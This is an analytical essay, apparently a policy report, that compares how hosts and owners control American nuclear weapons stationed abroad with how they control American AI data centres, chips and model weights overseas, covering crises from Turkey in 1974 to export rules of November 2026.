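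The Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko, says that he has a veto over the use of the weapons. He has also made a quite different claim, calling them "our weapons" and saying that Belarus will use them when necessary. Kristensen and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that Russia would let Belarus launch nuclear weapons on its own. A veto is more plausible, at least in a limited form, because Belarusian crews could refuse to fire their Iskanders or fly their Su-25s.

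Russia would not need those crews if it used its own forces. In December 2025 Lukashenko announced that Russia had deployed the Oreshnik missile in Belarus, and Russia later appeared to confirm it. The Oreshnik has a longer range and can carry nuclear warheads. If Russian troops control those missiles, Lukashenko could stop a launch only by persuading Moscow or by using force against Russian soldiers in Belarus.

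## Weapons in host states in crisis, from Greece and Turkey to Ukraine

No NATO host is known to have tried to seize an American nuclear weapon. But American officials have feared it several times, mostly in Turkey, where the army has overthrown governments and relations with Washington have often been bad. Ukraine was a more extreme case because it became independent in 1991 with thousands of Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory.

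The first scare came in Turkey, where the United States sent bombs in February 1959 and Turkish officers overthrew their government in May 1960. Staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later said that General Norstad, NATO's commander, had twice almost ordered all the weapons out of the country. According to the National Security Archive, Norstad denied this and said that officers had only checked that the routine evacuation plans were up to date.

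The committee's staff worried that coup leaders might take a weapon and use it to threaten rival units or the government. A coded lock only partly protects against this, because the threat could work as long as the plotters' opponents were unsure whether they could detonate the bomb.

Henry Owen, a State Department planner, had raised a different objection when officials were considering Jupiter missiles for Turkey. He wrote that the missiles would be a commitment that "could not easily be recalled if an irresponsible Turkish government came to power".

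### The Cyprus war of 1974

Greece and Turkey both hosted American nuclear weapons when they nearly went to war over Cyprus. On 15 July 1974 the military junta in Athens organised a coup on the island, and on 20 July Turkish troops landed there. American intelligence had warned that an incident could set off a full-scale war between the two allies.

James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, sent the US European Command an order as soon as Turkish troops landed on Cyprus. The OSD Historical Office's official Pentagon history, *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO’s Southern Flank*, records that the order covered aircraft in Greece and Turkey and surface-to-air missiles in Greece, but censors have blacked out what he told the command to do. The surviving words indicate that it was to take something "from" the missiles, so he probably ordered the Americans to remove nuclear warheads from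 both the aircraft and the missiles. Other accounts generally agree that American custodians took the bombs off the allied alert aircraft and put them into storage. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, told the British foreign secretary that the weapons in both countries "had been secured", but the National Security Archive's summary of the call does not explain how.

If that is what happened, the United States separated the weapons from the aircraft and missiles that could deliver them but left them in both countries, which was much faster than removing them. A Greek or Turkish pilot who took off without orders would then have had no nuclear bomb to drop. The coded locks should have prevented a detonation anyway, although some shorter-range weapons still had no locks.

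Even this limited step may have needed the hosts' help. Schlesinger soon received reports that the Turks were not cooperating fully with American efforts, although the censored text doesn't make clear which efforts.

Greece, meanwhile, did commandeer an American merchant ship towing ten barges of munitions, three of them meant for Turkey, and unload the cargo in Greece. Ordinary ammunition has no coded lock, so the Greek army could have used it at once. Schlesinger halted military shipments to both countries, but Kissinger was furious and told officials to describe any delays as technical.

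The junta fell within days of the Turkish landing. On 14 August the new civilian government withdrew Greek forces from NATO's command because the alliance had failed to stop Turkey. But Greece kept its seat in the Nuclear Planning Group, and American bombs stayed in the country until 2001.

### Turkey's takeover of American installations

Congress cut off arms sales and military aid to Turkey from 5 February 1975 because it believed Turkey's use of American equipment in Cyprus had broken a law limiting such equipment to self-defence. The United States supplied about 90% of the Turkish armed forces' equipment, so the embargo looked powerful. The Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that Turkey's air force would stop being an effective fighting force in about six months, and that its navy would be badly degraded in nine.

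The embargo also held back equipment that Turkey was already paying for, including 24 F-4E fighters that were costing it instalments, interest and even storage fees. An American government paper in the Ford Library shows that, as soon as the embargo began, Turkey warned that the United States was violating the mutual assistance provisions of the NATO treaty and of the 1969 Defense Cooperation Agreement. Turkey also implied that the agreements covering American forces in the country would need to be re-examined.

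On 24 July the House of Representatives voted 223 to 206 to keep the embargo, and Turkey announced its response the next day. President Ford (1975), in *Statement on Suspension of United States Military Operations in Turkey*, said Turkey was suspending all American activities at the joint installations and taking over "control and supervision" of them. He blamed the House, which he had repeatedly warned of such consequences.

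According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), Turkey abrogated its status of forces agreement with the United States. The OSD Historical Office says the agreement Turkey declared void was the one from 1969.

The takeover was fairly orderly. Turkey took administrative control of 25 installations, according to TIME's *Turkey Eyeless in Ankara*, but about 7,000 American technicians stayed to do what the magazine called "housekeeping". To check that the Americans had complied, a Turkish general asked the head of the American military mission to confirm that the main work at five installations had stopped, according to a State Department cable reproduced in loran-history.info's *Restrictions on US Military Activities Kargaburun and Izmir* (1975). The American replied that it had stopped at four intelligence stations. The fifth site, Kargaburun, was a navigation station that NATO ships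 relied on, and the embassy learned only on the evening of 27 July that Turkey meant to close it too.

Turkey hurt the United States by stopping the Americans from operating the listening posts, without having to operate them itself. Washington lost more than 80% of the information it had been getting from sites in Turkey, which cut its total information on Soviet missile tests by 15%. Information on Soviet forces around the Black Sea and in the south-western Soviet Union fell by half. A Pentagon official told the secretary of defense that the loss was much greater than expected, and that replacing even part of the source would take time, money and other countries' cooperation.

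Turkey left two bases open, Incirlik and Izmir, because of their NATO missions, according to Incirlik Air Base's *US bases transfer control to TUAF*. The Americans could keep using Incirlik, where they stored nuclear bombs, but only for NATO operations. This made sense for Turkey because its quarrel was with Congress and it still wanted NATO's protection against the Soviet Union. The alliance's involvement probably protected the base better than American ownership did, since the United States also had a large stake in the sites Turkey closed.

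### The plan to get the bombs out

American officials were still worried about the bombs at Incirlik. On 9 August 1975 Ford discussed them with Schlesinger and General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the National Security Archive, a still-secret development had raised doubts about the bombs' security. Brown said that during the takeover of the American facilities "a couple of Turks wandered into these areas", presumably the weapons storage areas.

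To avoid a "nasty incident", Schlesinger suggested telling the Turkish government that there had been some "mistake" and then getting the weapons out. The story would have let both governments avoid discussing whether Washington trusted Turkey. The plan would have depended on Turkey accepting the story, or at least not interfering while the Americans loaded nuclear bombs onto aircraft at a Turkish base.

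Brown was concerned that the guards' instructions gave the American officer in charge discretion to start shooting if he could not reach anyone outside the site. He wanted the officer to hold fire unless he faced an obvious raid. The existing rule made sense against thieves or terrorists, but it could also have caused a gunfight with an ally if a few of its soldiers had entered the site by mistake. A stricter rule would have given real raiders more time to get close. Brown thought the Turks had behaved very responsibly so far, and they made no move against the weapons.

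The embargo did not force Turkey to make concessions over Cyprus. Congress eased it in October 1975, but Turkey kept the American facilities closed. In March 1976 Kissinger signed a new agreement that promised Turkey $1 billion over four years and gave Turkish base commanders a larger supervisory role. Congress did not act on it before Ford left office, and the United States did not regain full access to its facilities until the embargo ended in 1978.

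Schlesinger complained that the Turks had learned "their blackmail power over U.S. facilities". He had a point, but the United States had similar power over Turkey's supply of spare parts. Each side could withhold something the other depended on, and each found that doing so provoked the other to do the same.

### Incirlik in July 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Rebel pilots flew F-16s over Ankara and bombed the parliament building. Turkish tanker aircraft from Incirlik refuelled some of the rebel fighters, so officers at a base that stored American nuclear bombs were helping the coup.

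The coup had largely failed by morning. On 16 July the Turkish authorities cut off outside power to Incirlik and closed the airspace to military aircraft, which halted American missions from the base against Islamic State. The Americans switched to their own generators. Flights resumed the next day, but the outside power stayed off for about a week.

On 17 July Turkish police arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, on suspicion of involvement in the coup. American newspapers reported that he had asked the United States for asylum and that American officials had turned him down.

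There is no public evidence that either the rebels or the government tried to reach the bombs. The Americans also had better physical protection than in 1975. Kristensen and colleagues found that a new security perimeter had been built in 2015 around 21 aircraft shelters at the base, and the bombs were in vaults beneath the shelter floors. But the Turkish government had shown it could stop flights and cut the power within a day, at a time when the United States might have wanted to fly the bombs out.

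### The argument over removal

After the coup attempt, several American specialists argued that the United States should remove its bombs from Turkey. Steve Andreasen, who had worked on arms control in the Clinton White House, wrote in the Los Angeles Times in August 2016 that the bombs had little military value because Incirlik had no aircraft to carry them. He also argued that their security depended on events in Turkey that the United States could not control. A report that month by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, called it an unanswerable question whether the United States could have kept control of the weapons if the coup attempt had turned into a long civil war.

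Eric Schlosser, who has written a history of nuclear accidents, said in The New Yorker that the vaults and locks might delay people with the right skills and equipment for only a few hours. Outsiders cannot check that estimate. He also pointed out that someone could do great harm without unlocking a bomb, by blowing it up in place and scattering radioactive material.

On the other side, Kori Schake, who had served on the National Security Council under George W. Bush, argued in The New York Times that stationing the bombs in Turkey did not make them vulnerable to capture and use, even if Turkey became hostile, because nobody could set them off without the codes. Anyone trying to take a bomb would have to get past armed Americans and open a vault, and Washington would notice the attempt almost immediately. The coup attempt had also collapsed within hours.

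Both sides could be right about July 2016, because they were mostly considering different dangers. The defences were probably good enough against rebels with one night to act and many other things to do. It is much less clear that they would have been enough against the Turkish state, which has an army, engineers and legal control over the base. Schake's argument depends on how long the lock would hold if such a state kept the bomb for months.

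The bombs reportedly remained for political reasons. In October 2019, during a US-Turkish dispute over Syria, The New York Times reported that American officials were reviewing plans to evacuate the weapons. One official said they were now essentially Erdoğan's hostages, because flying them out would effectively end the alliance with Turkey.

Removing the weapons might also have strengthened the case for a Turkish bomb, because an ally that loses its nuclear mission has one less reason to do without its own weapons. Erdoğan had recently complained that other countries had nuclear weapons and Turkey did not, saying "This I cannot accept", though it is hard to know how seriously he meant it.

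In 2019 the National Security Archive put the number of bombs at Incirlik at 50, but Kristensen and colleagues estimated 20 to 30 in 2023. The United States may have quietly removed some, or researchers may have revised their estimates. Kristensen and colleagues think the nuclear mission was still in effect in July 2023, when American air force leaders visited Incirlik to discuss the "surety mission", a term for keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control.

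### Ukraine's inherited arsenal

Ukraine inherited possession of the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. This was not nuclear sharing, because Ukraine had never agreed to host another country's weapons. Ukraine and Russia had no stockpile agreement, and they disagreed about who owned the weapons.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads. About 1,240 of them were on 176 intercontinental missiles, of which 130 carried six warheads each and 46 carried ten. The rest were for bombers. Ukraine also had several thousand shorter-range weapons, which military trains carried to Russia by May 1992. President Leonid Kravchuk suspended these shipments for a few weeks that spring, saying he wanted proof that Russia was dismantling the weapons. He later let the shipments resume, but he had shown that the weapons could not leave without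 Ukraine's cooperation.

Russia kept operational control of the strategic weapons. Missile crews could not launch without authorisation and codes sent through the former Soviet command system, which Russia now ran. Under an agreement signed in Minsk in December 1991, the Russian president would decide on the use of nuclear weapons only with the agreement of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the other republics with strategic weapons. This gave Kravchuk a formal veto. He had a special telephone line to Moscow but no known device for blocking a launch if Russia ignored him.

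Kyiv controlled almost everything else around the weapons. The bases were on Ukrainian land and used Ukrainian electricity. In 1992 Kravchuk's government claimed administrative control over the strategic forces, which meant that it paid, housed and supplied them. It also asked their officers to swear loyalty to Ukraine, and many did. The custodians at Volkel are Americans under American command, so their allegiance is clear. In Ukraine, men who had served in the same army had to choose between two states, and Russia could not be sure that those guarding the warheads would obey it.

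To use the weapons, Ukraine would have had to replace Moscow's codes and command system with its own and retarget the missiles. The most often cited published estimate is that this would have taken 12 to 18 months, though some estimates were shorter. Ukraine had unusual advantages, including a factory in Dnipropetrovsk that had built some of the Soviet Union's largest missiles. But no one knows how accurate the estimates were, because Ukraine never made a full attempt.

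Ukraine might have gained control of working weapons within a year or two, but maintaining them would have been much harder and perhaps impossible. It had no plant that could make or service nuclear warheads and had depended on Russia for both. As the warheads aged, they would have become less reliable and perhaps less safe.

### The bargain of 1994

In May 1992 Ukraine promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. But in July 1993 its parliament declared that Ukraine owned the weapons on its territory, and that November it approved an arms reduction treaty only on conditions that would have let Ukraine keep many of the weapons for the time being.

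Some Western scholars thought Ukraine should keep the nuclear weapons on its territory permanently. John Mearsheimer, an American political scientist, argued in Foreign Affairs in 1993 that nuclear weapons were the only reliable way for Ukraine to deter a Russian attack. His opponents replied that trying to take control of the weapons could provoke the attack they were meant to deter. The attempt would also have lost Ukraine American and European support while its economy was collapsing.

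Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk agreed in Moscow on 14 January 1994 that Ukraine would send all the warheads to Russia for dismantling. In return, Russia would compensate Ukraine for the uranium in the warheads by supplying fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations, and the United States would provide money and help with dismantling. In the first exchange, over ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads and Russia would send fuel containing 100 tons of low-enriched uranium. Because the exchange was staged, neither side had to trust the other with everything at once.

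The security part of the bargain worked differently. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders and not to use force against it. They committed mainly to consult if these promises were broken, and also to seek action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. Ukraine had asked for stronger guarantees, but American negotiators refused to promise to defend it.

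The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, and many Ukrainians now understandably regard the bargain as a terrible mistake. But in 1994 Ukraine gave up only the chance to try to build a working deterrent from weapons that Moscow still controlled, probably with both Russia and the United States opposed. The terms were still badly unbalanced, because Ukraine could not get its warheads back if Russia broke its word.

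### Delay, prevention and removal

A coded lock can stop people who have a weapon for only a short time. Rebels who hold a base overnight cannot use its weapons if the locks take a week to defeat. The same locks only delay a state that can keep the weapons indefinitely, unless trying to defeat them destroys the weapons' essential parts. Wiesner warned Kennedy of this limit in 1962.

The value of the delay a lock provides depends on what the owner can do before the lock is broken. The owner might send troops, negotiate, impose sanctions or disable the weapon. If the lock holds for a year but the owner needs two years to get the weapon back, the seizer could use it before the owner recovers it. The owner also has to know that the seizer has started trying to break the lock, or some of the delay will pass before the owner responds.

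By this measure, the locks in Ukraine were not enough by themselves. Ukraine was thought to need 12 to 18 months to gain control of the weapons, but the Moscow deal came 25 months after the end of the Soviet Union, and the last warhead left more than four years after it. If Kyiv had begun at once and worked without interruption, it might have gained control of some weapons before it agreed to return them. Ukraine's leaders chose not to, mainly because they wanted good relations with the West and feared Russia's reaction. The locks still helped, because they would have slowed any attempt to take control. Ukraine could not simply threaten to use the weapons during an argument with Moscow, and other governments would probably have learned of a serious attempt to take control in time to respond.

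Removing a weapon ends the danger of seizure, however skilled the host's engineers are, but the owner usually needs the host's cooperation to remove it. Schlesinger's plan in 1975 needed Turkish acquiescence, and in 2016 an American transport aircraft would have needed permission to land from a Turkish government that had just closed the airspace. In 1992, Kravchuk held up the trains by ordering a pause.

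The best time to remove weapons is therefore before a crisis, when the host is still willing to let them go. But the owner has the least reason to want them back at that point, and asking for them may damage the relationship, and governments have tended to wait. Once a crisis begins, the most an owner can do quickly may be to move weapons from aircraft into storage, as the Americans apparently did in 1974. The owner could also disable the weapons in place, which needs less help from the host than flying them out. But that would leave the host with the nuclear material, and the owner might later find that it had ruined the weapons unnecessarily.

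## American-controlled AI data centres abroad

In a crisis, an American cloud company can stop the use of its chips in a host state by closing accounts from the United States, without removing the chips. The host can stop it by cutting the power. Making the chips do different work is harder, and few of the parties can do it.

### Seven parts of a foreign site

A planned campus in Abu Dhabi shows how many parties one site can involve. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* puts its size at five gigawatts and its expected cost at more than $30 billion. The campus will house Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster involving the Emirati company G42, the AI developer OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

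The table below gives a typical division of control over a foreign site, though contracts vary.

| Part | Usual holder | Who can stop use | Who can redirect use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | The host state or a local owner | The host state, by cancelling a lease or permit | Nobody, from the land alone |
| Power | A local utility or a plant beside the site | The utility, the host government or an attacker | Nobody, from the power supply alone |
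| Building | The cloud company or a local partner | Whoever controls the doors, by keeping technicians out | Nobody, without access to the machines |
| Chips | The cloud company, or a local firm that bought them | The owner, or anyone on site who can unplug them | Anyone on site who can install new software |
| Administrator access | The operator's engineers | The engineers, by closing accounts | The engineers, by giving the chips another job or customer |
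| Model weights | The AI developer | The developer, by withdrawing the model | Anyone with a usable copy |
| Export licence | The supplier or operator, from the US Commerce Department | The Commerce Department, by refusing or revoking it | Nobody, though its terms can rule out certain customers |

The host has considerable power to shut down a site. Incirlik ran on its own generators for about a week in 2016, but a one-gigawatt cluster needs the output of a large power station. Some American developers put dedicated power plants beside their data centres, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes. Abroad, such a plant would protect a site if the local utility cut off its electricity, but probably not if the government cut off the plant's fuel.

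Administrator access matters most for redirecting the chips. American cloud companies generally hold it, along with control of updates and encryption, according to *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026). Some now share it to reassure foreign customers. EU residents operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, and Amazon plans to move to using only EU citizens as operators. Google offers a version of its cloud that customers can disconnect entirely from outside networks, so nobody in America can log in.

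These arrangements make it harder for the owner to shut a site off remotely, but they also put the passwords within reach of the host's police. A host that wants protection against remote shutdown is therefore asking the owner to accept a greater risk of seizure. An American commander who handed out lock codes in advance would have made a similar trade, gaining speed but losing security.

Who could redirect the cluster in Abu Dhabi depends on whose engineers have the administrator accounts, which country those engineers live in, and whether the developers keep valuable weights on the site. The list of partners alone is not enough to tell.

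### What a host would gain by seizing a site

A host that took over a one-gigawatt cluster would get about 500,000 chips, assuming each draws two kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. Brookings points out that processors such as Nvidia's H100 are small enough to smuggle, while the much larger Cerebras WSE-3 is far harder to steal.

The host could not use the chips immediately after a takeover, because the owner would probably notice within minutes and close the accounts. Unless the chips had locks of their own, the host could wipe the machines and install new software, a big job but a familiar one for people who run large clusters. This would probably take much less time than the 12 to 18 months estimated for Ukraine's inherited missiles.

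Whether the host also got model weights would depend on what was running at the time. A developer can encrypt stored weights and keep the key in another country, but the chips must decrypt the weights to run the model. Chavez notes that encryption likewise protects customers' data well in storage and in transit but not, by itself, during processing. Engineers are closing this gap with confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Chavez considers it incomplete so far, especially for large-scale training.

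A developer can also keep the weights of its best models at home and run only weaker models abroad. The cloud company has to install chips abroad, because it can't sell computing from a data centre without them.

The third possible gain is control of a service. If banks in neighbouring countries relied on the site, the host could threaten to interrupt their service. The host could probably not keep the service running for long without the company's accounts and engineers, but it might not need to. Turkey did not need to run the American listening posts it closed in 1975. Brookings worries about a slower version of this, in which American AI work comes to depend so heavily on foreign sites that the hosts gain leverage in any serious dispute.

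### What the host would lose

The host would lose software updates, spare parts, new American chips and the credentials that connect the site to its customers. The existing chips would keep working for some time. If 5% of them failed each year and the host could replace none, 86% would still work after three years (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). American intelligence expected the 1975 embargo to cripple Turkey's air force in about six months, so cutting off spare parts would probably put less pressure on a data centre than it did on fighter squadrons.

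Losing future chips would hurt the host more, at least while it was still building. The National reports that Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, plans an 84-megawatt project with Nvidia and wants more than six gigawatts of capacity by 2034. If Saudi Arabia broke American terms after that first project and could buy no more chips, Humain would have about 1.4% of the capacity it wanted. The threat of a cutoff would be much weaker if five gigawatts were already running, though the host would still want newer chips as the old ones became outdated.

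An owner has the most influence over a host early on, when the host also has the least to seize. A supplier keeps some of that influence by delivering chips in stages, much as Russia and Ukraine exchanged reactor fuel for warheads in stages.

### Diverting computing time without a seizure

A host or a local operator could get some of the same benefits without taking anything over. An operator might rent chips to a company whose Chinese ownership it had not checked, or had agreed to hide. A ministry might use its ordinary account for work the contract forbids. At a site with 500,000 chips, a monitor might easily mistake the use of 5,000 chips, or 1% of capacity, for normal variation in demand.

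Seizing a data centre would cause an immediate crisis with Washington, whereas a host that secretly diverts computing time keeps its updates, its spare parts and its place in the queue for new chips as long as nobody finds out. The American owner may not check closely, since it earns the same rent whether or not the host diverts computing time.

According to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, Chinese organisations have been getting around American limits on chip exports by renting computing capacity in other countries. American agreements with the UAE focus on preventing such diversion. Microsoft and G42 agreed governance terms in 2024, and the two governments later added security standards, audits and joint oversight. Chavez observes that the terms have so far mostly protected American technology from diversion and done less to protect the UAE from being cut off.

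### The Iranian strikes of March 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centre facilities in the Middle East. Iran was responding to Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation. According to Brookings, the strikes caused structural damage and interrupted power, and the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work.

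A lock would not have helped, because Iran did not want to use the chips. Attackers can put a large cluster out of action by damaging its cooling systems, transformers or generators, even if most of the chips survive. Owners can put data centres underground or surround them with anti-drone jamming and air defences, but Brookings doubts that these measures would reliably stop a long campaign by cheap drones.

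If the Iranian claim was right, Bahrain was attacked because of work it may have known little about, which an American company was doing for the American government. The NATO governments that refused Jupiter missiles could see what they were being asked to host, but a government cannot tell from outside whether a data centre is being used to stream films or analyse intelligence.

Even if a host promises not to seize a data centre, the owner still faces the risk that one of the host's neighbours will bomb it. Brookings suggests that the United States might end up making extra military commitments to defend data centres if large training clusters became concentrated abroad. It draws an imperfect comparison with Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made.

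### Sanctions, export controls and the American shut-off power

The owner of a data centre is usually a company, which has to obey its own government. Nuclear sharing has no equivalent party, because the United States government owns the bombs itself.

Chavez distinguishes two American powers that European politicians often treat as one. The "kill switch" is the power to cut off a service or the updates it needs. The "long arm" is the power to make an American company hand over data it holds abroad, under laws such as the CLOUD Act. Data that only the customer can decrypt is fairly safe from the long arm, but the American government can still order the company to stop serving that customer.

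The American government's power to cut off service comes mainly from two laws. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the Treasury can impose sanctions that make it illegal for American firms to do business with a named person or organisation. Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department can block the supply of American technology for a type of use, or to a listed party, a country or a category of user, including everyone of a given nationality. In either case the company must shut off whatever the order covers, regardless of its contracts.

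In the best-known case, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister. Khan then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had decided to disconnect him. The company later corrected this testimony, after reports that it had warned the court that all service would end unless the court cut Khan off.

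A threat may be enough. In February 2026 the Treasury proposed excluding the Swiss bank MBaer from the American financial system. The next day the bank dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure.

How quickly a cut-off works depends on who has administrator access. If an American company runs the site, its engineers can carry out a cut-off order within hours. If a local firm owns and operates the chips, the US government can block new chips, parts and updates, but it cannot log in and turn the machines off. A host that wants to avoid sudden interruption therefore gains more by running the site itself than by owning the land or the building.

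A company can also restrict service without an order from Washington, as SpaceX did when it limited how Ukraine could use its Starlink satellite network. A right to switch providers gives some protection against this, but much less against an order that binds every American provider.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the American AI developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models. The order followed reports that Fable could be jailbroken, or made to ignore its safety restrictions. Officials feared that the jailbreak created serious cybersecurity risks, whereas Anthropic called the flaw narrow and fixable.

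The order named no country or organisation, and covered people at allied institutions as well as everyone else. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for all users, including Americans. The government had reversed the order by early July. Chavez calls the order Washington's first use of export controls to take a working AI model off the market.

Hosting the chips would not have protected a foreign government, because the order applied to the models. A host could have had a data centre of working chips and still lost access to both models. To keep a model running against the developer's wishes, a host would need a copy of the weights, which the developer is trying to keep from it.

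Officials had a security argument for acting quickly if the flaw was as serious as they feared. But the order was very broad, and the owner disagreed with them about the danger. No ally had a vote on the order, and Anthropic's customers lost something they were already using.

Some G7 members reportedly discussed a "trusted partners" channel that would restore access to American models for vetted allies and firms. EU officials later made a similar request. European governments that talk about independence evidently also wanted their access back.

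### The hosts' complaint about dependence

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, said in June 2026 that the EU wanted to make sure "nobody has a kill switch" over its critical systems. The Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort services into four levels of assurance. The lowest would require infrastructure in the EU, and the highest would require full control of the supply chain, free of interference from outside countries. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for more sensitive work.

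Chavez doubts that changing the owner would solve the problem, since a European company may still run on American chips, software and updates. Britain had a similar problem with its Thor missiles, which relied on American spare parts. But the British government had more than a year's warning that American support would end. A European operator that lost its updates would also have time to look for alternatives, unlike a customer whose account had just been closed.

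The Dutch government blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which helps run DigiD, the national login system that residents use for tax, pensions and healthcare. It reaffirmed the decision on 13 October 2026. Biometric Update's *US defense of CLOUD Act puts digital ID procurement in focus* notes that there was no public evidence of American attempts to get DigiD data. The same government trusts American airmen with nuclear bombs at Volkel. The two decisions can be reconciled because an interruption to DigiD would affect people at once, while a bomb in a vault does nothing on an ordinary day.

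On 23 November Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told American diplomats to counter foreign objections to the CLOUD Act, according to a cable that Reuters reviewed. He argued that the proposed European law and a French security certification effectively shut American companies out of sensitive projects. The European Commission replied that its proposal balanced sovereignty with openness to like-minded partners.

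Gulf governments have instead sought American promises. Officials have called the American assurance of continued chip supplies to the UAE "ironclad", as long as the UAE keeps to the security terms. The assurance is not a law, so a later president could withdraw it, though breaking such a public promise would be embarrassing.

The Global Positioning System offers a stronger precedent. The United States used to deliberately degrade the civilian satellite signal. It stopped in 2000, and in 2007 it committed to building future satellites without the ability to do so. Once those satellites were in orbit, users no longer had to rely only on American restraint. Nobody has proposed an equally complete commitment for AI services, and a country worried about stolen weights or hostile users is unlikely to want to give up every means of cutting off access.

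Chavez instead proposes rules under which Washington could cut off a trusted partner only for specific reasons, such as diversion, evading sanctions or stealing model weights. Washington would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and essential public services would keep running during a cut-off. He wants Congress eventually to put these limits into law, because the powers they restrict already rest on permanent statutes. His exception for emergencies is the weak point, because it could become an escape clause like the one in the understanding on British bases.

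### The American security case

American officials and analysts worry about the reverse problem, in which the United States depends on the hosts. Brookings lists the risks as theft of chips and weights, sabotage, attack, long-term dependence, and host laws that can force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. It asks which kinds of work are safe to place in which countries, but does not conclude that American companies should stay at home. It has planned a series of papers on the question. Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer, supports the project through its charitable arm.

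Companies prefer to run inference near their customers because users notice delays, but training is much less tied to location. A company could therefore keep its most advanced training in the United States and serve foreign customers from local sites. Seizing the local sites would then yield less, though they would still hold chips and the weights of finished models.

### Trump's threat to tax foreign data centres

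On 20 November 2026 President Trump said that American companies building data centres abroad would face "a tremendous tax". According to AP's *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, he argued that China would otherwise take the data centres, and admitted that he had not yet told his own officials about the plan. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) quotes him as saying both that companies would not be allowed to build abroad and that they could if they paid. He also said he would stop a project in Finland, apparently a $15 billion investment by Google.

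Trump gave no rate, start date or legal basis for the tax. Congress holds the power to tax, as IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026) points out, and it is unclear what existing presidential power he could use instead. Two days later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said he had not spoken to the president about the tax. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said there was room to discuss keeping the most advanced training in America, but that everyday services had to be near their users. "You can't support Helsinki from New Jersey", he said, according to NDTV's *Microsoft Defends Overseas Data Centres After Trump Threatens Penalties*. The National still described the tax as a threat on 26 November.

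Hosts reacted cautiously. Alberta, which hopes to attract $100 billion of AI data centres, said it would wait and see. A former Canadian policy adviser quoted in Riehl's *Trump doesn’t want US data centres built in Canada* expected the idea to "blow over". In the Gulf, some businesspeople thought that less American competition might help local firms.

Their reaction points to a weakness in Trump's argument. If American companies stopped building abroad, foreign governments would still want computing power. Some would buy American chips and have local companies run them, so Washington would have no American operator to give orders to. Others might turn to Chinese suppliers. The tax would protect American chips and weights from foreign seizure by keeping them at home, but it would also weaken the shut-off power that American ownership provides.

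### The Commerce Department's November rule

The Commerce Department had issued a more concrete measure that same week, and it took effect on 19 November. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required licences to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, even those operating outside China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a data centre in a third country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to stop such rentals.

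The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of the numbers it handles. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates this to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. That is less than 0.1% of a cluster of 500,000 chips. Linked data centres that share work count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among them.

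The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If an existing data centre starts providing that much computing power to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products or posts.

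A separate part of the rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. So the Commerce Department was making it easier for American companies than for others to put chips in these countries in the same week that the president threatened to tax American companies for building abroad.

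Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for the UAE, with an exception for deals that involve only preapproved parties. The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government had never enforced, and with it a specific export control on model weights. The government still has its general powers over exports.

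The Commerce Department may not have the authority to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier advised that renting out computing power was a service outside the export regulations, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. BIS had also supported a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that it doubted its own powers. The House of Representatives passed that bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by 22 November. China has also objected, accusing Washington of interfering in China's cooperation with other countries.

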